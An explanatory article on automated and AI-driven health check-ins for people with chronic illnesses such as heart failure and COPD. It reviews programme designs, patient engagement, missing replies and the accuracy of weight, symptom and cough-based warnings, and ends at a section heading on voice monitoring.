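# Automated and AI check-ins for people with chronic illness: monitoring, early intervention and overreliance

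## What is an automated check-in, and how does it work?

An automated check-in is a message, questionnaire or phone call in which software asks a patient about their health between visits. Clinics and insurers use check-ins mostly with people who have long-term illnesses such as heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD, a lung disease that makes breathing hard). The patient answers by pressing a key, typing or talking. If the answer is worrying or the patient doesn't respond, the software can alert staff.

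The simpler kind is the scripted check-in, which has fixed questions and a fixed set of accepted answers. An AI caller is software that conducts the check-in by phone or chat and interprets free speech or text. Some AI callers use a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on large amounts of text and can hold an open conversation. Others use an older decision tree, which moves from one prewritten prompt to the next depending on which words it recognises. Scripted check-ins and AI callers both overlap with remote patient monitoring (called telemonitoring in older trials), in which patients take readings such as weight or blood pressure at home for clinical staff to review. For example, a programme that texts people to use their blood pressure cuff and send in the number is both an automated check-in and remote monitoring.

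### Why people get worse between visits

Someone with a chronic illness may see a doctor only a few times a year, but the illness can worsen between visits. Heart failure is a clear example. The heart pumps too little blood, and the body responds by tightening its blood vessels and retaining salt and water, which makes the heart work harder. The review *Unveiling the Systemic Impact of Congestion in Heart Failure* describes this overload as building over days or weeks. The result is called congestion, and it accounts for most hospital admissions for heart failure.

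Congestion develops in a fairly regular order. Pressure inside the heart rises first, then water collects in the lungs, and finally the patient gains weight, becomes breathless and seeks help, according to Spanos, Raptis and colleagues (2026), in *Imaging- and Device-Based Congestion Assessment to Guide Chronic Heart Failure Management*. A doctor who learns of the problem in the days or weeks before the patient seeks help can adjust the medicines, mainly diuretics, which make the kidneys pass more water. A European expert group, Bayes‐Genis, Pagnesi and colleagues (2025), in *Remote pulmonary artery pressure‐guided management of patients with heart failure*, concluded that changing treatment at this stage can prevent hospital admissions.

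Patients already get this advice on paper. The American Heart Association's *Self-Check Plan for HF Management* (2024) says that a sudden gain of more than 2 to 3 pounds in a day, or 5 pounds in a week, may mean their medicines need changing. *Influential Factors in Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure Patients* reports that European guidelines advise people who gain more than 2 kilograms in three days to inform their care team and raise their diuretic dose. An automated check-in applies the same kind of instruction without relying on the patient to remember it.

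A second reason to ask is that a phone call can pick up lapses in taking medicine before the body shows any sign of them. A 2003 study of people admitted with worsening heart failure, which Miller summarised for family doctors in *Tips from Other Journals*, found that such lapses were the major contributing factor.

Researchers disagree about how much time this leaves. Chaudhry and colleagues found in 2007 that weight gain begins at least a week before hospital admission, but Spanos and colleagues think that by the time weight changes, the chance to treat the problem with a larger dose at home has mostly passed.

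### The six steps

Every check-in, from a one-word text to a conversation with an AI caller, runs through the same chain:

1. Choose whom to contact, and when.
2. Ask.
3. Interpret the answer.
4. Sort it by urgency.
5. Route it to staff.
6. Act.

If any of the six steps fails, the patient's problem goes unaddressed. In a hypothetical system where each step worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, only about 53% of problems would get through all six. This is why a system that asks a very good question can still do very little for patients.

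Programmes can choose patients by diagnosis or after an event such as a hospital stay. Sanford Health, an American health system where two-thirds of patients live in rural areas, enrols people with COPD, heart failure, depression or diabetes and sends them short symptom questionnaires. *How are patients really doing?* (Berg, 2024) reports that patients stay in the programme for eight to ten months on average. Other programmes start when a patient leaves hospital. *Qualitative Analysis of an Automated Text Message-Based Post-Discharge Program*, by Ahn, Morgan and colleagues, found that 75% of the needs patients reported arose in the first two weeks, so it makes sense to ask often at first and less often later.

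The wording of a check-in question affects which problems it finds. A broad question ("do you need anything?") depends on patients recognising that something is wrong. A narrow one ("how many pillows did you sleep on?") doesn't require that judgement, but it catches only the problems its designers anticipated.

Interpreting means turning the reply into something the software can use. A scripted check-in looks for the reply on a list or compares a number with a set limit. An AI caller has to work out what the person meant, and the two kinds of system differ most in this step.

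The fourth step is triage, which means sorting patients or readings by how urgently they need attention. Penn Medicine's *Automated chatbot fields messages in hypertension program* describes a chatbot for employees with high blood pressure at the University of Pennsylvania's health system. The chatbot requests and logs readings, answers routine messages with scripted replies, and passes on whatever needs a clinician. Triage can rate a problem as less urgent than it is, which is called under-triage, or as more urgent, which is called over-triage.

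Three measures describe how accurately a system flags patients. Sensitivity is the share of true problems that it flags. Specificity is the share of patients without a problem that it leaves unflagged. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that turn out to be true problems, and it can be low even when the other two are high. If 1,000 patients answer on the same day and 10 of them are getting worse, a system with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 8 of the 10, along with 99 of the 990 who are fine. Staff then have 107 alerts, of which 8 are true problems, so the positive predictive value is about 7.5%. This happens because nearly all patients are fine on any given day, so even a small error rate among them can produce many more false alerts than true ones.

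Routing means passing the problem to a person who can act on it, which health services call escalation. This may be a note in an inbox, a call to a care manager or a live transfer to a nurse. The patient may wait seconds or days, depending on the method.

Someone has to act on a check-in by ringing the patient, changing a dose or finding an appointment, and people forget this step. Bayes‐Genis and colleagues make the same point about a much more sophisticated technology, a sensor implanted in the heart. In an early trial, its readings helped only where doctors changed the treatment in response.

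### The Pennsylvania texting programme, message by message

The University of Pennsylvania's health system has published its check-in script in unusual detail. The programme texts patients for 30 days after a hospital stay. It grew out of COVID Watch, which, according to Penn Medicine, used automated daily texts to check on people recovering from the virus at home. *Evaluation of an Automated Text Message–Based Program* (Bressman, Long and colleagues, 2022) describes a first version that ran in a single primary care practice from January to August 2021. A second version covered 30 practices in 2022 and early 2023.

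In the first version, staff found patients through a daily list of people discharged from hospitals across greater Philadelphia. A nurse called each patient within two business days, as the practice already did, and mentioned the texts. Patients who did not answer still entered the programme and could leave it by text. The second version also required patients to have a medium or high risk score in their health record.

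On the first day the patient received a text explaining how to ask for help and opt out. It also asked whether they had an appointment with their own doctor or a specialist in the next two weeks. If they answered "no", the practice received the reply immediately so that someone could help arrange one. Check-ins began the next day and became less frequent over the month.

*Patient Interaction Phenotypes With an Automated SMS Text Message–Based Program* (Profka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that typically asked patients, "Is there anything we can help you with today?" The software accepted only Y, Yes, N and No. A "no" ended the exchange. Any other reply triggered the message "I don't understand that response", followed by the valid choices. So a patient with heart failure who typed "my legs are swollen", which a nurse would want to know, would get an error message. A reply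 more than a day late also counted as an error.

Most patients coped with this, but among the 1,731 who sent at least one text, Profka and colleagues identified a group of 170 whose messages triggered the error about 41% of the time. The software could process only single words, and these patients averaged 4.6 words a message, compared with 1.7 in the most engaged group.

Patients who answered "yes" chose from a menu of options worded like "I don't feel well" or "I need help with my medicines". The options sorted needs into five categories: symptoms, medicines, appointments, help at home, and everything else. They sorted needs by type, not by urgency, so someone with new chest pain and someone with a mild cough would both choose "I don't feel well".

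The request then went to an inbox in the electronic health record, and the practice promised a phone call within one business day. Patients could also text the word "Call" at any time. But in the 2021 version, staff read the inbox only during business hours. Under this design, a person who asked for help on a Friday evening might not hear back until Monday.

After three unanswered messages, the software sent an extra one asking whether the patient wanted to continue or needed help. If the patient didn't answer that either, the texts continued at their usual pace. At Sanford Health, by contrast, a care manager gets in touch when a heart failure patient stops responding.

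This created a modest amount of work for staff. Bressman and colleagues counted 301 requests in the single practice, an average of 1.4 a day. Of these, 260 came in reply to a scheduled check-in and 41 came from patients who texted unprompted, though every patient could do so. People seem much more willing to mention a problem when prompted.

A randomised trial tested the second version. Such trials assign patients by chance to either a programme or a comparison group, so later differences between the groups are likely to come from the programme. In this trial, the comparison group got usual care, which was the single phone call from a nurse. *Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources* (2024) reported no significant reduction in returns to hospital.

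### The forms in use

The oldest form is the automated phone call, which patients answer by keypad or simple voice response, for example by pressing 1 if their breathing is worse than yesterday. It works on a landline and does not depend on the patient's eyesight. Two-way texting needs only a basic mobile phone, and health systems that offer both tend to use it more. By April 2024, Sanford Health had sent more than 82,000 automated texts and about a tenth as many automated calls.

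App questionnaires can show more and link to the patient's record, but they need a smartphone and someone willing to open the app. Atlantic Health, an American health system, has put a chatbot in its app. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal, reported in May that the app serves people with uncontrolled diabetes and high blood pressure around the clock, draws on about 5,000 clinical guidelines and uses patients' health records to flag changes in medicines.

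Some automated check-ins prompt patients to take a measurement with a home device, as well as or instead of answering questions. NYU Langone Health in New York supports about 4,500 patients a month this way and collected over 100,000 blood pressure readings in 2024, according to Rodriguez, Andreadis and colleagues in *Integrating Generative AI into Remote Patient Monitoring*. The volume of readings burdened clinicians, which was one reason for adding generative AI. A larger programme at Ochsner Health had about 30,000 current patients in March 2025, according to the AMA's *Ochsner Health’s digital program recognized for BP management* (2025).

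AI callers are the newest form of automated check-in, and high blood pressure has been an early use for them. The condition suits the technology because it is common, often causes no symptoms, and can be reported as two numbers. Emory Healthcare in Atlanta had AI voice agents call 2,000 older adults, who either gave a recent reading or took one during the call. Becker's Hospital Review covered the project in *Emory Healthcare enlists AI agents for at-home cardiac care* when Emory's researchers presented it in September 2025.

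### Fifteen thousand calls in twelve days

The biggest of these recent deployments came that December, when Advocate Health, a non-profit system with 69 American hospitals, used what it calls a conversational AI tool to phone more than 15,000 patients with high blood pressure in 12 days. The tool led each patient through a series of prompts to take their blood pressure and report the result. Advocate Health describes the deployment in its own July 2026 report, *Care Without Boundaries*.

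The report opens with a call that shows the whole chain. A 67-year-old woman had a blood pressure of 172/99 at her doctor's office, well above the usual American target of under 130/80. She went home with a cuff, and the clinic heard nothing more. The AI caller, nicknamed Anna, rang to ask for her latest reading. The woman attributed the clinic result to "white coat syndrome", pressure that rises only in front of a doctor. The caller explained why a home reading still mattered and guided her through taking one, which was 196/114. It immediately transferred her to a nurse, who arranged a prompt appointment. The call lasted about 11 minutes. The Pennsylvania texting script would have answered her remark about white coats with a list of valid choices. A chief executive picked this story for the foreword, so it doesn't show how the other calls went.

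About 274 patients had abnormal readings and another 1,200 had normal ones. Together they make up roughly a tenth of the people on the list, so the effort produced no reading for about nine in ten. It is also a little unclear whether the 274 received follow-up care. According to the July report, they "were offered" it. In its August press release, Advocate Health (2026) described them as "connected with care", which is a stronger claim.

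Accounts also differ on who these patients were. Advocate Health describes them as people with high blood pressure. AONL's *Advocate Health uses AI-outreach tool for patients missing follow-up appointments*, a summary from an association of nurse leaders, describes them as patients who had been hospitalized for high blood pressure and then missed their follow-up. The second group would be sicker and harder to reach, so the difference affects how to interpret the totals.

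It is also unclear whether the calls used an LLM or a decision tree, since "conversational AI" could mean either. An LLM is more likely, because Hippocratic AI (2026), a company that sells LLM-based callers to hospitals, features Advocate Health's calling agents in a whitepaper. The company adds that agents for continuing care of high blood pressure, rather than one-off calls, are already in use. AONL mentions heart failure, diabetes and COPD as possible next uses.

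## Do patients keep answering, and what does it cost them?

If a hospital reports that 80% of patients "engaged" with a check-in programme, it could mean that 80% were reached on a working phone, answered once, completed a whole check-in, or were still answering months later. Answering a phone call is different from completing the check-in because many people hang up partway through, and monitoring a lifelong illness requires patients to keep answering over the long term.

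Response rates in the Pennsylvania texting programme of 2021 differ widely depending on who is counted and when. Bressman and colleagues counted 604 hospital discharges that qualified for the programme, and staff enrolled 430. Of those, 22 had a phone number that didn't work. Of the remaining 408, 338 answered one of the first two messages. That is the 83% the study highlights, but only 56% of everyone who qualified. At the end of the month, 165 people answered the closing question, or 27% of everyone who qualified. It asked whether they would recommend the programme, so some people who ignored it might still have answered a question about their health.

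Patients can also stay enrolled without answering most messages. *Patient engagement with an automated postdischarge text messaging program* (2024) followed 1,324 patients of a large university hospital. Of these, 63% stayed in the programme for its full 30 days, but the typical patient who stayed replied to a third of the messages, and replies became rarer over time.

For completed check-ins, the most detailed figures come from older automated phone calls. Vidyanti, Wu and Wu (2014), in *Low-income minority patient engagement with automated telephonic depression assessment*, analysed 3,180 scripted calls to low-income patients with diabetes in Los Angeles. The calls screened for depression and asked about pain, medicines and self-care. Patients completed 49% of them. In another 30% they picked up but didn't finish, and the remaining 21% reached nobody or had to be rescheduled. (The article's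 text swaps the last two figures, but its detailed breakdown gives them this way.)

Completion fell from 55% in the first six months to 43% in the next six. Patients may have grown bored, or they may have stopped answering because nobody seemed to be paying attention. At six months they left the care programme whose staff had been following up on their answers, and after that their own doctors received only selected results.

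Some programmes keep patients answering for much longer. In *A Mobile Health Intervention Supporting Heart Failure Patients and Their Informal Caregivers*, patients completed 90% of 15,709 weekly automated calls, with no decline over the trial. *Patterns in the Use of Heart Failure Telemonitoring* found that 74% of 150 Dutch patients sent their weight at least three times a week for at least 42 weeks of a year. But in Tele-HF, a large American trial, only 55% were still using the system at the end, according to *In-Home Cardiovascular Monitoring System for Heart Failure*.

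Much of this variation probably comes from who takes part. The Dutch patients were stable, most had mild symptoms, and all had joined a trial. Completion rates also vary with setting. *Feasibility of an interactive voice response system for monitoring depressive symptoms* compares rates for automated calls in several countries: 54% among people with depression in Bolivia, about 65% in Honduras and Mexico, about 80% among Spanish speakers in the United States, and 85–90% among American English speakers with chronic illnesses other than depression. A clinic that enrols everyone on its list is unlikely to match the 90% that a trial gets from volunteers.

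### Four kinds of texter

An average reply rate also hides large differences between patients. Profka and colleagues studied the 1,731 people in the Pennsylvania trial who had sent at least one text. They used k-means clustering to sort these patients into a chosen number of groups, each made up of people who were similar in how often, how quickly and at what length they wrote, and in how often the software rejected their messages.

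| Group | Patients | Check-ins answered | Messages rejected | Returned to hospital within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enthusiasts | 1,029 | 91.6% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Minimalists | 515 | 35.2% | 4.4% | 19.4% |
| Nonadapters | 170 | 39.1% | 40.8% | 20.0% |
| High needs responders | 17 | 82.4% | 18.5% | 52.9% |

Returns to hospital include emergency department visits. The table leaves out people who never replied, who made up about a fifth of those assigned to the texts, according to *Automated Text Message-Based Program and Use of Acute Health Care Resources*.

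The minimalists understood the rules and mostly didn't reply, but they weren't necessarily uninterested. They reported symptoms about twice as often as the enthusiasts did (12.4% against 6.4%). Some of them may have treated the texts as a way to ask for help and ignored them when they felt fine, in which case a missed reply usually wouldn't mean that something was wrong.

The software kept rejecting the nonadapters' wordier messages. These patients were older, averaging 69 against 65 for the whole sample, and took nearly five hours on average to reply, while the enthusiasts took less than an hour. Profka and colleagues suggest coaching them or switching them to another medium, and a phone call seems the obvious choice.

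The 17 high needs responders sent about three messages a day, and 11 of them asked for a call outside the scheduled check-ins. Nine of the 17 returned to hospital within 30 days, six of them in the first week. This looks like a strong warning sign, but with so few people, the true readmission rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The researchers also did not adjust for other differences between the groups, and they chose to use four groups partly because that number separated these patients from the rest.

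How the researchers counted messages may also have created part of the link. They divided each patient's messages by the number of days before readmission, and the programme sent most of its texts early. Someone who exchanged six messages in two days and was then readmitted would score three a day, while someone who exchanged the same six and stayed home would score far lower by the end of the month. But phoning 17 people out of 1,731 would cost a health system very little, so it may be worth doing even on weak evidence.

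### Prompts, portals and phone calls

Patients answer far more often when something prompts them. *Prompted Text-Based Vital Sign Recording Versus Unprompted Electronic Medical Record Entries* (Wu, 2026) compared two programmes at the University of Michigan that asked people with advanced heart failure for their weight, blood pressure and pulse every day. One sent 301 patients a daily text with six questions, which they answered by replying. The other relied on 589 patients remembering to log in to a website and fill in a longer form, though some got reminder calls. The typical texted patient responded on 67% of the days when a text arrived, while the typical website patient entered something on 2% of the days they were enrolled.

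Those two percentages have different denominators, and Wu warns against comparing them directly. But that can't explain most of the gap, since 67% would fall to 2% only if the "daily" texts went out about one day in thirty. Selection bias is a more serious concern. Nurses decided whether to use the texting system and whom to enrol, and they may have picked patients they expected to reply. The texts also had fewer questions and needed no password, so it isn't clear how much of the difference came from the reminder itself.

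Black patients made up 20% of the texted group and 10% of the website group, and the texted patients were four years younger on average. Wu found no significant difference in hospital admissions or emergency visits between the two programmes, or between patients who replied often and those who replied rarely, but the study was too small to rule out a useful effect.

Users of a Turkish health app had to start nearly every conversation with its assistant themselves, as it sent only one reminder, on the eighth day. The assistant understood speech and text using older language software rather than an LLM. Colakoglu, Durmus and colleagues (2025), in *User Engagement with A Multimodal Conversational Agent for Self-Care*, found that 58% of the app's 24,537 users had only one session. Only 3% of those who gave their age were 60 or over, but they came back more than any other age group, averaging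 four sessions each. Older people may be hard to recruit to such tools, but those who start may be willing to keep using them.

An automated prompt can do worse than a phone call from a person. Chacko (2026), in *Chatbot Outreach in Value-Based Preventive Care*, studied outreach by Northwell Health in New York to nearly 42,000 people who were overdue for preventive care between 2021 and 2023. A scripted chatbot texted patients to ask for consent, then opened a chat on a web page. Patients contacted by the chatbot had 30% to 65% lower odds of getting the overdue routine visit, blood pressure check or cancer screening than those called by staff. The exception was diabetes care in 2023, where the odds were 81% higher with the chatbot.

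Chacko suggests that the chatbot did worse because its script was rigid, privacy rules can force patients to click several times before they see the message, and many people now suspect that unexpected texts are scams. But staff chose the method according to their workload and each patient's history, so the groups may have differed from the start. The study also measured whether patients completed an appointment or test, which is much more to ask of them than answering a question about breathlessness.

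We can't tell from this study which patients each method reached, because it left out messages and calls that failed to get through and people with no known address. With the method of contact taken into account, women were more likely than men to complete routine visits, and in some years people in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods were less likely to complete blood pressure, cancer and diabetes care.

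### The work of being monitored

Each answer takes a little effort, which adds to treatment burden, the work that managing an illness demands of the patient. *Factors Associated with Treatment Burden in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* separates this from the burden of the illness itself, such as pain and disability. Two people with the same diagnoses can have very different treatment burdens, and tasks that are easy one at a time can overwhelm someone who has to do all of them. In *Treatment Burden Among Diverse Middle-Aged and Older Adults with Multimorbidity*, Quiñones, Markwardt and colleagues (2024) measured treatment burden with a 15-item version of a questionnaire, scored from 0 to 150, on which scores above 59 are considered unsustainable.

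The simplest way check-ins add to patients' load is by being frequent. The six daily questions in Michigan add up to about 2,200 answers a year, not counting the time patients spend weighing themselves and taking their blood pressure. Patients also get the same questions every day and will mostly give the same answers.

The load grows when a patient has several conditions, each with its own programme. Someone with heart failure, diabetes and COPD could get three sets of messages and have to report the same blood pressure twice. Chen and Ye (2026), in *Digital health technology burden and frustration among patients with multimorbidity*, cite earlier studies in which patients complained about entering the same data into systems that don't share it. *Implementation barriers and facilitators of digital health interventions for older adults* adds that frequent log-ins, manual entry and multiple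 devices can exceed what an older person is able to see, remember or physically do.

Chen and Ye also analysed a 2024 national survey of American adults, including 3,753 with diabetes, high blood pressure, heart disease or lung disease. More than half of each group agreed that digital health tasks were frustrating: 61% of those with two or more of these conditions and 54% of those with one. The gap is modest, and people with several conditions were also older and poorer, which may account for some of it. The question covered all digital health tasks, so it doesn't show how people feel about a short text message.

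Check-ins can also be tiring because they remind people that they are ill. *Exploring Self-Tracking Practices of Older Adults with CVD* (Dai, Pakianathan and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier research in which heart patients said that tracking made them feel "sick", and in which frequent or unclear feedback caused anxiety and fatigue. Many patients in that research also felt safer when they could see changes they would otherwise have missed. They preferred alerts that were specific and concerned something unusual.

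Dai and colleagues then asked eight heart patients aged 64 to 82 to keep a diary for a week and interviewed them about it. They appreciated quick daily summaries and found notices of abnormal readings, such as a low heart rate, particularly useful. Patients could join only if they had used a wearable device for at least two months, so the study provides little evidence about people who had tried one and given up.

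Patients in Los Angeles seem to have valued the people behind the calls. Clinic staff told Vidyanti and colleagues that patients felt someone was "on their side" and that they could reach a person when they needed one. This account is second-hand, but it fits the drop in completed calls after staff stopped following up. The Pennsylvania patients were also positive. Their answers to the closing question scored +67 on a scale from −100 to +100, though these answers came from the 165 people still replying after a month.

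Whether a check-in adds to or reduces a patient's work seems to depend on how much work their illness already involves. *Impact of Digital Interventions on the Treatment Burden of Patients* found mostly positive effects among people with a medium or high burden, although some tools were slow or hard to use. People with a lighter burden often saw self-management tools as unnecessary and as one more responsibility. Tahsin, Steele Gray and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the relationship between telehealth utilization and treatment burden*, say that remote care in general can likewise save patients work or pass the clinic's work on to them. A daily text is probably worthwhile for a patient if it replaces a weekly trip to the clinic, but it only adds a chore if it replaces nothing.

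### What silence means

The software records a missed reply the same way whether the patient is well, bored, confused or too ill to pick up the phone.

Patients who don't respond usually have ordinary reasons. In Los Angeles, staff phoned the 284 patients who had left automated calls unfinished and reached 282 of them. The most common reason, given by 43%, was that the call came at a bad time. Others wanted to talk to a person, had a poor connection or had lost their phone service. Twenty gave reasons such as unclear instructions or forgetting they were in a study. Many of these problems can be fixed, for example by letting patients choose when they are called.

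But illness also keeps some of the patients who most need monitoring from answering. *SMS-text messaging for collecting outcome measures after acute stroke* compared 142 patients who replied to texts with 208 who didn't. Those who didn't reply had more severe strokes, stayed in hospital longer (7.6 days against 5.5) and were less likely to go straight home (48% against 70%).

The best evidence on whether missed reports predict admission comes from BEAT-HF, a Californian trial that asked people to send in their weight every day for six months after a hospital stay for heart failure. Haynes, Tancredi and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Adherence to Weight Telemonitoring With Health Care Use and Death*, analysed 538 participants who had sent at least three weights. They compared weeks when a patient sent more weights with weeks when the same patient sent fewer, which rules out fixed traits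 such as conscientiousness as an explanation. For each extra day of weights sent in a week, the rate of hospital admission in the following week was 11% lower and the rate of death was 19% lower. There was no clear link with emergency visits.

These effects compound over successive days. Under the assumption in the statistical model that every day counts equally, a patient who sends nothing for a week has more than twice the admission rate (1 ÷ 0.89⁷ ≈ 2.3) and more than four times the death rate (1 ÷ 0.81⁷ ≈ 4.4) of one who reports daily.

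Haynes and colleagues suggest that people who feel weak stop weighing themselves, and that people who stop may also be skipping their medicines or eating too much salt. They don't think that weighing itself protected anyone. Staff may also have rung patients who stopped sending weights and sent some of them to hospital, but this wouldn't explain the deaths. Timing could also play a part, because patients sent the fewest weights in the first week after leaving hospital, when the risk of going back is high. The researchers adjusted for months in the study, but this may not have removed the effect completely.

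Two other studies support the same conclusion, but more weakly, because they compare different people with each other. Among the Dutch heart failure patients, 23% of those who lapsed had been in hospital for heart failure in the six months before the study, compared with 8% of those who kept sending weights. *Clinical Outcomes on Remote Monitoring Compliance in Patients With Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* studied people with an implanted device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms. About 15% of those who sent fewer than two scheduled transmissions a year died, compared with 7% of the rest.

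So silence carries some information, but it is too common to make a good alert on its own. The BEAT-HF patients sent no weight on 47% of possible days. If all 538 had been enrolled at once, staff would have faced about 230 missing reports a day. Reporting also dipped at weekends and was lowest in December, when many people are busy. Haynes and colleagues recommend alerting staff when a patient's own pattern changes. By that standard, a week of silence from one of the Pennsylvania enthusiasts would be worth a phone call, but the same silence from a minimalist might not be.

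### Who is left out

Some patients never receive a check-in. In the 2021 Pennsylvania programme, staff did not enrol people who had no phone that could text or who couldn't text in English. These people and those who declined made up 174 of the 604 discharges, and Bressman and colleagues had no separate count for each reason. The stroke programme lost 151 of its 530 patients at this stage because they had no valid contact details on file. In *Establishing an Independent Mobile Health Program for Chronic Disease Self-Management Support*, a trial of automated calls in Bolivia, 19% of participants never successfully received a call.

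Language is one of the easier barriers to remove. The Los Angeles programme called people in their choice of English or Spanish, and completion was 49% in both. *Engagement with a Text-Based, Bilingual Blood Pressure Monitoring Program during Postpartum* found that new mothers who preferred Spanish were more engaged than those who preferred English. They were recovering from childbirth rather than living with a long illness, but the result suggests that low reply rates among people who speak other languages may often be due to the language of the script.

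In Bolivia, people with more than 12 years of education had 2.4 times the odds of completing a call compared with people who had six years or fewer. In the 30-day programme at the university hospital, patients with lower health literacy replied less, as did men and Black patients. In the Pennsylvania study, Black patients made up 59% of the "minimalists" but 38% of the "enthusiasts". These studies don't establish the reasons for these differences. If staff focus on patients who reply, the programme will give more help to those who were already easier to reach.

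Researchers have studied hearing and memory much less. Automated calls work poorly for people who are hard of hearing, as do texts for people who can't see a small screen, yet neither Profka and colleagues nor Wu broke down their results by hearing or sight. BEAT-HF excluded people without the cognitive or physical ability to take part, so it provides little evidence about patients with dementia, who may be among the least able to notice and report that they are getting worse.

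Automatic enrolment avoids some of these problems and hides others. It includes people who would never volunteer, so the Pennsylvania results are a better guide to ordinary practice than most trials. But the 2021 programme also enrolled patients who missed the nurse's call, so someone who was confused, very ill or no longer using that number could be sent texts for a month, read none of them, and still count as monitored.

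## Can answers and home readings give warning in time?

Even if a patient answers every check-in, the answers only work as a warning if something in them changes before the crisis, early enough for treatment to take effect. The change must also stand out from ordinary variation, because weight goes up and down with food and drink, and people with lung disease have good and bad mornings. The international definition of a COPD flare-up, or exacerbation, given in *Monitoring of Physiological Parameters to Predict Exacerbations of Chronic Obstructive Pulmonary Disease* also requires symptoms to worsen beyond normal daily variation, and the worsening must lead to a change in medicines.

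Researchers usually test a warning sign by checking whether an alert came within a set number of days before each crisis. A system can score well on this test just by alerting often, since even an alarm that went off at random every few days would come before nearly every hospital admission. Sensitivity, the share of crises preceded by an alert, therefore means little without the number of alerts on ordinary days.

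### Weight and symptoms in heart failure

The printed weight rules given to heart failure patients do badly at giving warning in time. Cuba Gyllensten, Bonomi and colleagues (2016), in *Early Indication of Decompensated Heart Failure in Patients on Home-Telemonitoring*, followed 91 patients in Germany and Spain for an average of ten months. They divided the records into two-week periods and compared those that ended in an admission for heart failure with the rest.

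| Rule | Fortnights before an admission with an alert | Other fortnights with an alert | Alerts that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of more than 2 lb in a day (American guideline) | 67% | 44% | 1.4% |
| Gain of more than 2 kg in 3 days (European guideline) | 13% | 13% | 0.9% |
| Gain of more than 5 lb in a week | 20% | 6% | 2.7% |
| Best weight trend | 33% | 9% | 3.2% |
| Best chest fluid trend | 60% | 4% | 10.9% |

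The European rule triggered an alert as often in ordinary fortnights as in those before an admission, so it did not help predict admissions in this study. The one-day rule triggered an alert before two-thirds of admissions, but it would also have alerted patients in nearly half of ordinary fortnights.

The weight trend in the table compares the patient's average over the last nine days with the average over the last 20, which smooths out daily noise. The chest fluid trend uses a vest that passes a weak electric current through the chest. Resistance to the current falls as fluid builds up, and the software adds up small departures from the recent average and sends an alert when the total crosses a limit. The chest fluid trend worked best, but about nine in ten of its alerts were still false, mainly because fewer than 1% of fortnights ended in an admission.

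These percentages are rough because they come from so few admissions. Only 15 had enough weights beforehand to analyse, so the European rule's 13% is two admissions, and the vest's 60% is six out of ten. The researchers excluded nine other admissions because the patients had sent fewer than three weights a week. As BEAT-HF showed, people often stop weighing themselves when they are getting worse, and a weight rule can't detect that decline without readings.

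Other studies of weight have found similarly low sensitivity. Abraham and Abraham (2025), in *Remote monitoring in heart failure*, cite a trial called FAST, in which a gain of 3 pounds in one day or 5 pounds in three days preceded 22.5% of episodes of worsening heart failure. This threshold also produced 4.3 false alerts per patient per year. *Perceived symptoms as the primary indicators for 30-day heart failure readmission* found no link between readmission and daily weights, weight trends or weight changes. But it cites a later analysis of a large drug trial in which patients who gained weight after leaving hospital were readmitted more often and died sooner. It may well be that weight gain identifies a group at higher risk but doesn't help a nurse decide which patient to ring on a given day.

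*Evaluation of a New Telemedicine System for Early Detection of Cardiac Instability* reports that a French system had 100% sensitivity, 86.7% specificity and a positive predictive value of 71.7%. Its specificity was almost the same as that of the European weight rule, yet most of its alerts were true, mainly because of what the researchers counted. They classified each patient once over a whole year, and about a quarter of patients had a confirmed alert in that time, so true problems were far more common than in any single fortnight. They also counted milder problems. A phone consultation resolved 22 of the 39 alerts, and only three led to a hospital stay. Five of the 11 unconfirmed alerts came from inaccurate measurements, mostly of weight.

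The title of the readmission study suggests that questions about symptoms may be more informative than weight, but the warning may be short. In *Cordio HearO Voice Monitoring System Highly Sensitive, Predicts HF Events Days Early* (Abraham, 2026), the cardiologist William Abraham says that changes in both symptoms and weight become visible only two or three days before admission. Chaudhry and colleagues found a longer warning for weight, of a week or more. Two days is enough time to raise a diuretic dose if somebody reads the answer the same day, but a practice that replies within one business day could use up half of that time.

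### Questions and coughs in COPD

Researchers have tested check-in questions more clearly in COPD, by comparing a daily questionnaire with a physical measurement in the same patients. In *Domiciliary Cough Monitoring for the Prediction of COPD Exacerbations*, Crooks, den Brinker and colleagues (2021) studied 28 people in Hull, England, who had severe disease and frequent flare-ups. For 90 days, the patients answered eight yes-or-no questions each morning while a microphone by the bed counted their coughs. The questionnaire triggered an alert if the score reached 5 out of 11, or 4 on two days running. The cough monitor triggered one if coughing rose well above that patient's usual level on two days out of three.

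The questionnaire triggered an alert in the eight days before 37 of 42 flare-ups (88%), compared with 14 of 31 (45%) for the cough monitor. Both gave an average of 3.4 days' warning. The questionnaire is not clearly the better tool, though, because it gave 109 false alerts in 1,084 ordinary days, compared with 13 in 1,062 for the cough monitor.

If false alerts fall at random on one day in ten, the chance of at least one in any eight-day period is about 57% (1 − 0.9⁸). Crooks and colleagues therefore think chance explains most of the questionnaire's apparent successes. The same calculation for the cough monitor gives about 9%, so its 45% is much harder to explain by chance. But they developed the cough alert on these same patients, so it might do worse on new ones.

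The questionnaire was weak partly because of the word "usual". Some patients answered "yes" every day when asked whether they were more breathless than usual. Nearly half of the 1,840 daily answers reported increased coughing, but these answers did not correlate with changes in the number of coughs since the day before. Crooks and colleagues tried to fix this by comparing each patient's score with their own baseline. False alerts dropped to about one in 67 days, but the questionnaire then caught only 41% of flare-ups, and the average warning time fell to one day.

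Breathlessness can also understate a flare-up. *Efficacy of multiparametric telemonitoring on respiratory outcomes in elderly people with COPD* explains that patients who are getting worse often move around less, which keeps their breathing comfortable and delays recognition of the flare-up. Someone who has spent three days in an armchair can truthfully report no change in their breathing, so asking what they did yesterday might reveal more. The article also notes that tiredness or swollen legs are the main symptoms of some severe flare-ups, which a script that asks only about breathing would miss.

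Home oxygen readings may help warn of flare-ups in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). *Domiciliary pulse-oximetry at exacerbation of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease* followed 31 patients for a total of 2,705 days and found that a score combining heart rate and blood oxygen could distinguish the start of a flare-up from stable disease reasonably well. In a later pilot trial, *Once Daily Versus Overnight and Symptom Versus Physiological Monitoring to Detect Exacerbations*, a similar score from overnight readings was past its threshold for seven days before treatment began. According to the trial's report, COPD services have no standard way of setting alarm limits for these readings.

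### Listening for fluid in the voice

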